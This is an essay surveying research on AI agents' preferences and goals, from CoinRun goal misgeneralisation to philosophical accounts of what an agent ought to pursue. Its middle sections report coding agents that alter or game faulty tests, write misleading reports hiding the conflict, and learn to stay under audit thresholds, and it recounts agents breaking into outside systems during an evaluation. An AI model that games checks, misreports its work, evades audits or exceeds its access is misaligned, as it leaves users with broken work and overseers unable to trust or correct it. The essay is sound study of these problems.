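The standard example of an agent learning the wrong goal from a correct reward comes from the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

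The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to move right. This is goal misgeneralisation, and the researchers distinguished it from failures of skill, in which the agent died or got stuck.

If the standard is what the designers wanted, the reward function in CoinRun matched it, but the agent's preferences didn't match the reward function. Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so training didn't favor either goal.

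An agent with the wrong goal can also look fairly successful. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that got a moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The researchers thought the small difference might come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester who only counted the standard agent's coins would have concluded that it was trying to get them, which it probably wasn't.

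More varied training largely fixes the problem. The 2021 experiments found less goal misgeneralisation when the coin was placed randomly more often during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level went for coins anywhere in the level. The 2023 researchers instead let the agent keep learning in the new levels without any reward information. Their agent turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

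The researchers knew what to vary because they knew that the coin had always been at the end of the level. Developers who train a language model on thousands of kinds of task are unlikely to have a full list of what has coincided with reward.

### Do capable agents come to seek reward?

Turner's account fits CoinRun, since the agent learned something that had correlated with reward. But CoinRun agents are simple, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a reason to expect something different from a very capable AI that never stops learning. The essay describes a hypothetical AI with two learning processes, one that improves its knowledge of the world and one that adjusts its desires to predict reward more accurately. The longer both continue, the more closely the AI's desires fit the reward function, including the function's mistakes. If human approval counts as reward,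 for example, the AI may eventually find that kidnapping people's families is a good way to get approval.

Developers could try to prevent this by ceasing to adjust the AI's desires at some point. But then its desires might depend on the order of its experiences, as Joan's did, and it would have to extend them to situations they had never been adjusted for. The AI therefore risks the CoinRun agent's mistake if the adjustment stops too early, and reward hacking if it never stops. The AI might also act to protect its current desires, as people do when they refuse to try cigarettes for fear of addiction. This helps if its desires are already right, but makes them harder to correct if they aren't. The essay concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, so it offers reasons to worry rather than evidence.

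There is now some evidence from existing models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models to hold opposite beliefs about what graders prefer and measured how much the models' behaviour changed. Models that had been through reinforcement learning but no safety training tended to follow the graders' preferences over those of users or developers. On some coding and alignment tasks, this tendency grew during a training run for OpenAI's o3. Training a different model to hack its rewards also strengthened the tendency.

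This is a problem for Turner's prediction, because a habit left over from past rewards shouldn't change when the agent acquires a new belief about graders. But the result doesn't show that the models want reward for its own sake. A model may follow a grader's preference because it treats that preference as a clue to what the task is, or because doing well with graders serves some other aim. The models also lacked the safety training that developers usually give before release.

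In other recent work, the trained behaviour looks more like habit. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models against two equally accurate reward models. One favoured confident detail, and the models trained on it learned to invent facts about things that don't exist. The other favoured displays of diligence, and the models trained on it learned to deflect factual questions.

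In principle, a developer could find out which kind of agent she has by convincing it that the grader now dislikes altered checks. A coding agent that seeks the grader's approval would stop altering them, while one with a habit of altering checks would continue. She might prefer the approval-seeker, which at least responds to correction, but it would behave well only while it believed a grader would notice if it didn't.

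### Tasks that language models choose

Researchers can give a model a choice rather than infer its preferences from how developers trained it. In one experiment for *AI Revealed Preferences*, twenty models chose between a shorter version of a task and one with twice as many items, then did the version they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. At the same length of output, the models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one. This difference was greater in more capable models.

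In another experiment, the models chose between questions, most of them from Quora. The researchers reported the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. These are Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by about 174, so a question with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance of being chosen. The scores below show the effect of a single feature when the question's other features stay the same. They are pooled across the models, and each is converted into a percentage.

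| Feature of the question | Elo effect | How often models would pick it over a comparable question without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

The first two rows are roughly what developers aim for, but the aversion to unwelcome honesty is not. Someone who asks whether his novel is ready to send to publishers, when it isn't, may need a candid answer more than most users do. A model meant to help him should be at least as willing to take his question as a more comfortable one, but all twenty models showed a strong aversion to such questions. The researchers call this covert sycophancy. They suggest that training has taught models not to flatter people openly, but that the tendency survives as a preference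 for avoiding the subject.

The models most liked questions that the researchers had designed to resemble leisure. To create these, the researchers first let each model write whatever it liked, and 84% of the 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. They then had a language model write questions that would prompt such essays. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine categories of real questions. When given web search and other tools, the models varied more in their interests. Some drew fractals, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

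The researchers argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. The models avoided tedious work, which companies want them to do, and real estate tasks, which nobody seems to have trained them to dislike. But this argument relies on what developers would want to reward, and CoinRun shows that an agent can learn something its designers didn't intend from rewards they did intend. The researchers also couldn't test when the preferences appeared, because they had no access to the models from before the final stages of training. Writing quality may explain part of the leisure result, since models prefer well-written questions, and an AI wrote the leisure questions while members of the public wrote the others.

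The researchers describe preferences like these as neither aligned nor misaligned, and compare them to people's private tastes. That seems fair for a preference about fractals. A doctor may dread giving bad news and still give it well. Similarly, a model that would rather not answer the novelist might still tell him the truth when it has no other question to answer. The preference matters if the model works less hard on tasks it dislikes or steers conversations away from them. A 2026 attempt to get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences, cited in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found no reliable effect.

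### How coherent are these preferences?

The claim that language models have anything like a utility function comes mainly from *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They measured only stated preferences, by asking models to choose between descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. More capable models had stronger preferences and contradicted themselves less often.

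*AI Revealed Preferences* reports the same trend for choices that models had to act on. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of circular preferences was −0.67. But some of the weaker models often chose an option based on whether it came first or second. When the researchers left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for work tasks, and the latter could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the figures that include every model, since a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting what models will do, but it means that part of the improvement with capability is just that better models pay less attention to the order of the options.

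These experiments also forced the models to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models don't have to. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and gave them 3,000 moral dilemmas in which these values conflicted. They then compared each model's rankings of the values from the two tasks, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and negative numbers mean the orders tend to be opposite.

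| Answers allowed | Agreement between stated values and choices in dilemmas |
|---|---|
| A definite choice both times | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed for stated values only | Higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed both times | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models were the same throughout, so a figure for how well their stated values match their choices means little unless we also know which answers they could give. Agreement rises when a model can decline the abstract comparisons, probably because it then answers only those it has a firm view about. When models can also decline the dilemmas, some give a neutral answer to nearly all of them, leaving too few definite choices for a reliable ranking. The near-zero figures therefore don't show that the models' choices contradict their values.

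"It depends" can be a good answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, just as it can be for someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet. A model that would rather give this answer has an incomplete ranking, and may have no most-preferred outcome to compare with the one it ought to pursue. Forcing a model to choose hides this, especially in an experiment like this one, where the models' answers involved no randomness, so a model with hardly any preference would give the same definite answer every time.

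This problem is less serious for the aversion to unwelcome honesty. The twenty models' answers involved randomness, and the researchers adjusted for position bias, so a model with no preference should have picked questions calling for such honesty about half the time. The estimated rate was only 14%. An option to abstain might have made the aversion look weaker, but forced choice is unlikely to have created all of it.

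Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied the slightly different question of whether models can give a consistent account of someone else's preferences. They described a traveller or tenant to a model and asked what that person would pay. Suppose the model says the person would pay at most $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another. If both rooms cost $180, the second should remain the better deal until its price rises by $60. When they asked the model directly about the price change, its answers were often inconsistent with the amounts it had given.

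All six models failed a test of whether one set of values could explain all their answers. The best-fitting values were off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, it clearly favoured opposite offers under the two ways of asking in 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons. People are also inconsistent about prices, but Ford and colleagues didn't test any, so we can't tell whether the models were less consistent. Still, an agent that booked hotels this way could choose a different room because a programmer had reworded a question, even though what the traveller wanted hadn't changed.

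### Models that reject cheating and then cheat

A model that cheats at a task may not know that the user would object, so cases in which it has rejected that kind of cheating when asked are more telling. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models a series of work dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. The models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers when answering as themselves, and 64 times in 700 when told to assume human impulses such as stress and frustration. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it in either condition.

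The same models then worked as coding agents on twenty small tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For instance, a program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone. They were also told that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program to satisfy the faulty one.

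| Model | Cheated, out of 120 attempts | Cheating attempts in which it clearly explained the conflict to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never endorsed a shortcut, took one in 86% of its attempts. Its choices as an agent were a much better guide to what it would do than its answers to the dilemmas. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because in 97% of all the cheating attempts, the model's reasoning recognised that the test and the specification conflicted. (Ozer and Nti added Gemini and Kimi after the main experiment, so those two results are exploratory.)

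It is less clear that these models preferred cheating to honest work. The instructions told them to follow the specification, but also implied that only a program that passed every test would be acceptable, so a conscientious employee might be unsure which mattered more. To test whether this ambiguity mattered, Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave the faulty test failing, and that it could report the conflict. With this guidance, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. The high cheating rates therefore seem to reflect how the models resolved an ambiguity, rather than a preference for passing tests that would persist under clear instructions.

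Ambiguity doesn't explain the reports as easily. Kimi usually broke the specification openly and asked the user to correct the test, as if it had made an honest guess about which instruction mattered more. In 98 of its 120 attempts, Gemini recognised the conflict in its reasoning but either left it out of its report or misrepresented the program. An agent that thought it was doing what the user wanted would have had little reason to say the program followed the specification when it didn't. By the standard of the agent's role, a misleading report is worse than satisfying the faulty test, because it prevents the user from correcting the mistake.

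Models also cheat on tasks that can be done honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play text games in which they could cheat, for example by finding a hidden answer or exploiting a planted bug. The models cheated in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In smaller experiments, most models cheated more as the games became harder, and a model that had cheated once was very likely to cheat again if it could remember earlier games.

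The average is hard to interpret, because some players would consider it fair to use a bug that the rules don't mention. Cheating rates also depended heavily on the opportunity. GPT-5.4 never looked up a hidden answer but exploited the planted bug in 28% of runs. The runs in which the instructions explicitly forbade hacking are the most useful for our question, because the rule was unambiguous. In those runs, five models cheated less often but still did so occasionally.

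Similar behaviour has caused trouble outside the laboratory. Ozer and Nti recount that in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to improve their scores. In September, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare website that nobody had told it to visit. We can't tell from these incidents how often such behaviour occurs, or whether the agents wanted high scores or had learned habits that used to produce them. But the incidents make it difficult to dismiss the laboratory results as a product of contrived tasks.

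### What makes models cheat less

Small changes in the situation often affect how much agents cheat, which would be surprising if cheating came from a fixed ranking with altered checks at the top. Besides clarifying the instructions, Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file. Kimi's cheating fell from 57 of 60 attempts to 26 of 60, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 97% to 75%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often as before. When Ozer and Nti analysed the five models in the main experiment together, as planned, the effect was too weak to be statistically reliable. The clearer instructions reduced cheating much more than the warning about an auditor, perhaps because they covered what the agent should do when it couldn't succeed.

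Auditing an agent that is still in training can also teach it to evade audits. Wang and colleagues found early signs that models learn to stay just below the threshold that would trigger an audit. The coding agent that hides its changes to avoid a fine behaves similarly.

Another approach is to change the model's internal activity. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. None of the stories mentioned cheating. The researchers compared the models' internal activity during the two kinds of story and found a pattern associated with a task going badly. When Qwen3.6-27B worked on coding tasks with contradictory tests, this pattern grew stronger over the ten or so steps before the model cheated, and faded afterwards.

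The researchers then weakened the pattern directly, which cut Qwen's rate of cheating on one task from 97% to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but it kept submitting honest repairs for longer. Strengthening the pattern on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The pattern therefore has some causal influence on cheating in Qwen, but it doesn't make cheating inevitable, since most of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs turned to cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern didn't distinguish runs that ended in cheating from those that failed honestly.

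Qwen's most-preferred option, if we infer it from behaviour, can therefore change during a single job. With the same training and instructions, the model may rank another honest attempt first after two failures and editing the tests first after twenty. A developer who tested it only on easy tasks would see no conflict between its preferences and its role, just as CoinRun's designers saw none while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

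Removing the pattern altogether doesn't solve the problem either. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues weakened it by twice as much, Qwen stopped cheating on that task. But in 13 of 20 attempts it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after being told that the test had failed. Such an agent would leave the checks unaltered, but its user would still have a broken program.

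## What besides preference could settle what an AI agent ought to pursue?

A user whose coding agent returns a broken program can complain that it didn't do its job, even if she doesn't know what it prefers. People complain about broken kettles in much the same way, though kettles have no preferences. So what an agent ought to pursue may depend on its purpose, the role it fills, the reasons that bear on its choice, or what it judges to be good. To settle what the agent ought to pursue, any of these would have to show when its most-preferred outcome is wrong, without needing a further standard to justify that judgment.

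### What the agent is for

A heart has no preferences, but it can still fail at its function by pumping badly. Many philosophers of biology hold that pumping is the heart's function because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive to breed and so explains why hearts exist today. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies the same idea to trained systems. Training preserves the features of a network that have the right effects and modifies the rest, so a preserved feature has the function of producing the effects it was preserved for.

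Something can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. In an old counterexample that Butlin repeats, a leaking gas hose poisons anyone who tries to repair it, so the leak persists, but poisoning people isn't its function. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than offering a general formula.

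Butlin thinks that a whole system has a goal only if it learned in a particular way. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by comparing its labels with the correct ones, and its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. It has a function but no goal. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, saw only how each move changed the score, and its moves affected what it faced next. Its learning rule adjusts the estimated value Q of a move in proportion to

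R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best move in the next state. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room worth 10, that γ is 0.9, and that the current estimate for opening the door is 2. The difference is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises. The system comes to open doors because of what lies behind them, and for Butlin this kind of history is what gives a system a goal.

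A function is a promising standard because it can differ from what the agent now tends to do. The CoinRun agent's habit of running right survived training because it led to the coin. The habit's function is therefore to reach coins, and an agent that runs past one is malfunctioning. CoinRun's designers would agree, but this conclusion doesn't depend on their opinion.

The coding agent is a harder case. If its habit of altering the checks survived because passing checks earned reward, the habit is performing its function. But Butlin points out that every real learning process comes from natural selection or from designers, so learning has functions too. The developers ran the training to get an agent that repairs programs, and by that standard the training failed. So the agent's history supports two functions, one based on what training rewarded and the other on what the developers intended.

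The designers' intention seems a better standard than what training rewarded. If a faulty factory machine makes leaking kettles, they are bad kettles even if the machine followed its settings exactly. And if the standard were whatever training rewarded, we could never say that the reward was wrong. But designers can intend anything, and a program built to cheat pensioners out of their savings is working well when it does so. Butlin doesn't deny this, because by "norm" he means any non-arbitrary standard of correct or better performance. The appeal to function therefore has the same problem as the appeal to preference, because what the designers intended may not be what the agent ought to pursue.

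It also makes too much depend on an agent's past. Butlin argues that a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move would not be an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to the consequences of its moves. Two coding agents could then behave identically although only one had a goal, and a user left with a broken program would have the same complaint against either.

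### What the agent's role requires

Her complaint is about what anyone who takes on repairing her program owes her, whatever their history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI with obligations of this kind. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people a system affects should negotiate its standards. The result would be many systems under different norms, instead of one that serves humanity's combined preferences.

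One argument that preferences can't settle what an agent ought to pursue is that they change over time and between contexts, so "what the user prefers" may not identify a single target. Combining many people's preferences adds another confusion. A rater judging whether an answer is polite applies a particular norm, and developers misread her verdict when they treat it as her overall preference.

The role-based view works well for the case where a user wants the checks altered because a customer is coming to inspect the program. The customer has a stake in how coding agents behave, and customers would be very unlikely to accept a standard that let agents fake test results. So the agent ought to refuse, even if nobody in the conversation wants it to.

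Standards for an AI agent's role can be unfair even when people agree to them. A letting company and its tenants might negotiate standards for an AI system that handles repairs, but tenants who need a home by Friday will agree to almost anything. If the right standard is whatever people actually accept, it again depends on their preferences, and also on their bargaining power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for principles that people could justify to one another. These would protect the tenants, but only by relying on a view about which terms are fair, and the tenants' agreement doesn't establish that. The appeal to role therefore also leaves a question open, but a more useful one, since tenants and customers can take part in an argument about fair terms.

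Even an agreed standard can fail if an agent looks for ways around it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a reinforcement learner with normative advisers, software components that weigh arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The design builds on an earlier system that considered the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. While developing the new design, Alcaraz identified a problem similar to reward hacking, called norm avoidance, in which an agent deliberately brings about an exception to a norm.

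Suppose a coding agent may edit a test file only if the file is damaged. The agent could damage the file and then edit it. A rule against damaging files would help until the agent found another loophole. People who take on the job of fixing programs rarely need this second rule, because they understand that the first one exists so that users can trust the tests.

### Principles in ordinary language

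AI companies also write down standards for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) classes both approaches as "values-as-text" because they express values in ordinary language and rely on a language model to work out what the words require.

Text has advantages over a reward function because it can include the reason for a rule, its exceptions, and guidance on which consideration should give way when two conflict. It is also easier to inspect. A customer can read a company's principles and object that they allow agents to mislead third parties, but she would learn very little from the billions of numbers in a reward model.

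Edelman and colleagues object to stating values in ordinary language, as both documents do, so their criticism applies whatever the documents say. Ordinary language can express a slogan as easily as a considered value, and its form doesn't distinguish the two or show how one value supports another. They warn that AI moderators working from vague principles may ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur, and that developers will have to keep patching principles that fail in new situations. They prefer "thick models of value", which represent values in a structured way and distinguish them from cravings and passing fads. For example, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

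The slur example is a good argument against vague principles but a weaker one against written principles in general. A written principle can include the reason slurs are forbidden, which is that they demean people, and a competent reader would then see why a reclaimed slur is different. Structured models also require judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as a value and what counts as a craving. Edelman and colleagues suggest relying on what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. That is sensible, but in the past most people have wrongly regarded some people's love as illegitimate.

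Suppose a company revised its principles to let its coding agents alter users' checks. The agents might follow the new text faithfully, although Ozer and Nti found that agents don't always follow their instructions. Users would still have good grounds for complaint, and the company couldn't answer them by pointing to the revision. Written principles communicate a standard, but the people who write them may also prefer something other than what the agent ought to pursue.

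### Acting for the right reasons

A coding agent might leave the checks alone because its user relies on them, or because an auditor is watching. The files would look the same either way, but many people would think the agent had got things right only if it acted for the first reason. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss this difference as "fittingness", which concerns how an agent responds to its situation. In their example, a donor to Doctors Without Borders responds fittingly if she gives because people are dying, but not if she gives because it makes her look good, even though the doctors receive the same money.

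A reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, as the fact that people are dying counts in favour of donating. Reasons can explain why someone ought to act, justify the action afterwards, and guide the person who is deciding. A reason still counts when it is outweighed. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you are saving a drowning child, you have done the right thing, but you apologise because the promise still gave you a reason to go.

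From this, Knoks and Slavkovik derive two tests for reinforcement learners. The first is whether the design includes a distinct reward function for morality. If it does, a policy can be morally right by being the best according to that function, and calling the agent's behaviour "moral" is shorthand for saying that it follows such a policy. Without such a function, they think, there is no basis for calling the behaviour moral. The second test is whether an overall verdict can be explained, within the design, by the reasons for and against. An ordinary reward function does badly on this test because it gives one number for each step, and numbers can always be added up, even though a promise and a danger to life seem to be considerations of different kinds. If someone asks the agent to justify itself, it can only answer that it maximised the reward.

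They apply these ideas to three published designs. In the first, from 2016, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman imagined an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but can ask a companion. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. Asking first has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 if asking is free, the wrong choice earns nothing, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Under the same assumptions, killing at once has an expected value of 1.5 and baking at once has an expected value of 0.5. The best policy is therefore to ask, and then to kill if the companion recommends it.

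Knoks and Slavkovik credit this design with a "true" ethical utility function, so moral words at least apply to it. But they find its morality very odd, since killing three people is right in one of its possible worlds. They also note that the agent asks because asking maximises its expected reward, so its policy is only incidentally one of the moral ones.

The second design, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, taught Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. One algorithm learned a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, and another chose at each moment between the resulting policy and one that pursued points. The learned reward function combined the penalty for eating ghosts with rewards for doing well in the game. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that it represents neither morality nor self-interest, so there is no basis for calling Pac-Man's restraint moral.

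They rate the third design more highly. It comes from Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, and it has a separate reward function for each of several values and ranks the values by priority. Each value can then stand for a different kind of reason. But the ranking is the same in every situation, even though which value matters more can depend on the situation. A child's life matters more than a dinner with a friend, but a child's wish for an ice cream may matter less than a promise. The design also treats the agent's own achievement as an ethical value and lets it rank above some of the others, so the agent will sometimes choose its own success over something morally more important.

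*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) makes this last choice an explicit setting. In its model, a robot has sets of values ranked by priority, and its "degree of morality" is where its desires rank among them. For example, a hospital robot delivers blood and desires to deliver it on time. Its first value is not to harm anyone, and its second is not to leave doors open. If it can be on time only by leaving a door open, and nobody will be harmed either way, it will leave the door open only if its desire ranks above the second value.

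| Degree of morality | Order of priority | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punctuality, no harm, closed doors | Leaves the door open |
| 2 | No harm, punctuality, closed doors | Leaves the door open |
| 3 | No harm, closed doors, punctuality | Closes the door and arrives late |

The robot with the highest degree of morality isn't obviously the best one. A nurse waiting for the blood would probably choose degree 2, which keeps the robot from hurting anyone to save time but doesn't make it overly concerned about doors. The degree measures how far the robot puts its listed values before its desires, so how good a setting is depends on which values are listed.

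Knoks and Slavkovik's first test has the same limit. A designer could label any function "moral", including one that rewards a cleaning robot for using a single cloth in the kitchen and the bathroom. We would then know from the test how to use moral words about that robot, but not whether it ought to clean that way. Knoks and Slavkovik recognise that something else has to settle this, and say that explaining why a fact is a reason takes a substantive ethical theory, such as a utilitarian theory about consequences or a Kantian one about dignity. Appealing to reasons therefore leaves the question to ethics, where philosophers have long worked on it without agreeing.

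### Wanting whatever one believes is good

Perhaps designers could let the agent judge for itself what is good. If an agent's desire for each outcome exactly matched how good it believed that outcome to be, it would most prefer the outcome it judged best. Its preferences could then be wrong only if its beliefs were wrong, and beliefs respond to evidence and argument in a way that bare preferences may not.

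The philosopher David Lewis argued that this is impossible. In *Desire as Belief*, which he published in 1988, he defended the Humean view that desires alone move us to act. His opponent holds that a rational agent desires things to the extent that he believes them good. Write A° for the claim that A is good, P for the agent's probabilities, and U(A) for the strength of its desire for A. The opponent's view, as Lewis formalised it, is

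U(A) = P(A°).

Lewis added a plausible assumption, that merely learning that A is true doesn't change how much the agent desires A. The usual argument for it is that the desirability of a visit is an average over the ways the visit might go, weighted by how likely each is if the visit happens. Learning that the visit will happen leaves those weights alone. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, call this assumption invariance. If the agent's desire matches its belief both before and after it learns A, invariance gives

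P(A° | A) = P(A°).

So A and its goodness have to be probabilistically independent, which means that learning A is true must not change how likely the agent thinks it is that A is good. But ordinary learning can destroy this independence. Suppose Alice thinks it 50% likely that she will visit her parents and 50% likely that visiting them would be good, and she regards the two as independent. Her sister, who knows everything, then tells her that either she will go or going would be good, or both. This means that if Alice stays at home, she will miss a good visit.

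| Possibility | Before the message | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes, and going is good | 25% | 33% |
| Alice goes, and going isn't good | 25% | 33% |
| Alice stays, and going would be good | 25% | 33% |
| Alice stays, and going wouldn't be good | 25% | 0% |

The message rules out the last row and leaves the others equally likely. The probability that going is good is now two thirds, but given that she goes, it is one half. If her desire always matches her belief, learning that she will go must reduce the desire from two thirds to one half, but under invariance, her desire can't change. Lewis concluded that desire can't always equal belief in this way, except in trivial cases.

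Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, proved a stronger version of the result and argued that Lewis's opponent can resist it in any of three ways. She can adopt a form of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. Invariance can then fail, because learning that you will do something may change your view of the circumstances and so of what the act would cause. She can also reply that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express what she believes.

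Bradley and List think the problem is the kind of news Lewis relies on. They separate factual matters, such as whether Alice goes, from evaluative ones, such as which kinds of visit are good. If the probability of every complete possibility is the probability of its facts multiplied by the probability of its values, then purely factual news never changes the agent's beliefs about values, and desire can match belief without contradiction. This works best if desire has to match belief only for complete descriptions of the facts, because a visit might be good or bad depending on how it goes.

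The sister's message mixes facts with values. Once Alice has heard it, learning that she will go is evidence that going is less likely to be good, so she can reasonably want the visit a little less. This makes invariance implausible in the case where Lewis needs it. Bradley and List make the same point about an athlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump. She would like high jumping to count for more in deciding who is a good athlete, but if she learned that she was about to sprint well, she might want sprinting to count for more.

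This reply is convincing because Lewis's result excludes one exact equation under particular conditions and does not rule out agents that care about what is good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers an equation that Humeans and their opponents can both accept, in which a rational person's desire for a thing equals its expected goodness. If Alice thinks the visit is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, her desire for it should be 6. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, show that the Humeans' opponents can also avoid Lewis's result if what is good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that Lewis's proof rests on a false assumption.

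None of these replies shows that the agent's beliefs about goodness are true. A Caligula who sincerely thought cruelty was good would satisfy Broome's equation by wanting as much cruelty as possible. Piller similarly points out in *Doing What Is Best* that the idea that we should do what is best doesn't tell us how to find out which option that is. An agent whose desires follow its judgement can therefore still want the wrong things if its beliefs about goodness are false. In practice, it would want what it ought to pursue only if its judgement were reliable, and one might hope that a sufficiently intelligent agent's judgement would be.

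### Would greater intelligence bring better ends?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the standard argument against this hope. He defends the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use this skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to cure diseases. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

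Bostrom's thesis is easier to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but it doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire for something else might override them, or an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. The thesis is also compatible with there being objective moral facts that anyone who fully understood them would act on, because an agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty this understanding requires. Similarly, Bostrom says that Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays may be irrational but could still be very good at planning.

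Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged the orthogonality thesis in 2022. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports their argument and defends Bostrom against it. Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence is supposed to outperform people in every kind of thinking, including moral thinking. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same, and to see that making endless paperclips isn't worthwhile. They think orthogonality is false only on the broad reading of "intelligence" that arguments about uncontrollable machines require.

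Dung replies that being able to answer a moral question is different from caring about the answer. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still go on making paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but if it wants only paperclips, it would expect a new goal to lead to fewer of them, so it normally has no motive to change.

People do change their deepest goals, though, and Dung offers two explanations. One is that our final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very persuasive, since hunger strikers refuse food for political causes they came to by reflection. His other explanation, that machines may differ from people, is better. But the argument about paperclips assumes a machine with a single settled goal. The language models tested so far have less tidy preferences, so they may have few settled goals to protect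 from reflection.

Peter Railton's claim is more modest than Müller and Cannon's and harder to answer. He suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice what matters for knowledge may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, an intelligent system would tend to develop moral abilities by default, and these might be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. Dung points out that this is consistent with orthogonality, which concerns what is possible, not what is likely. He also gives Railton the reply he gives Müller and Cannon, that moral ability isn't moral motivation. But whether the two tend to develop together in machines is an empirical question that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

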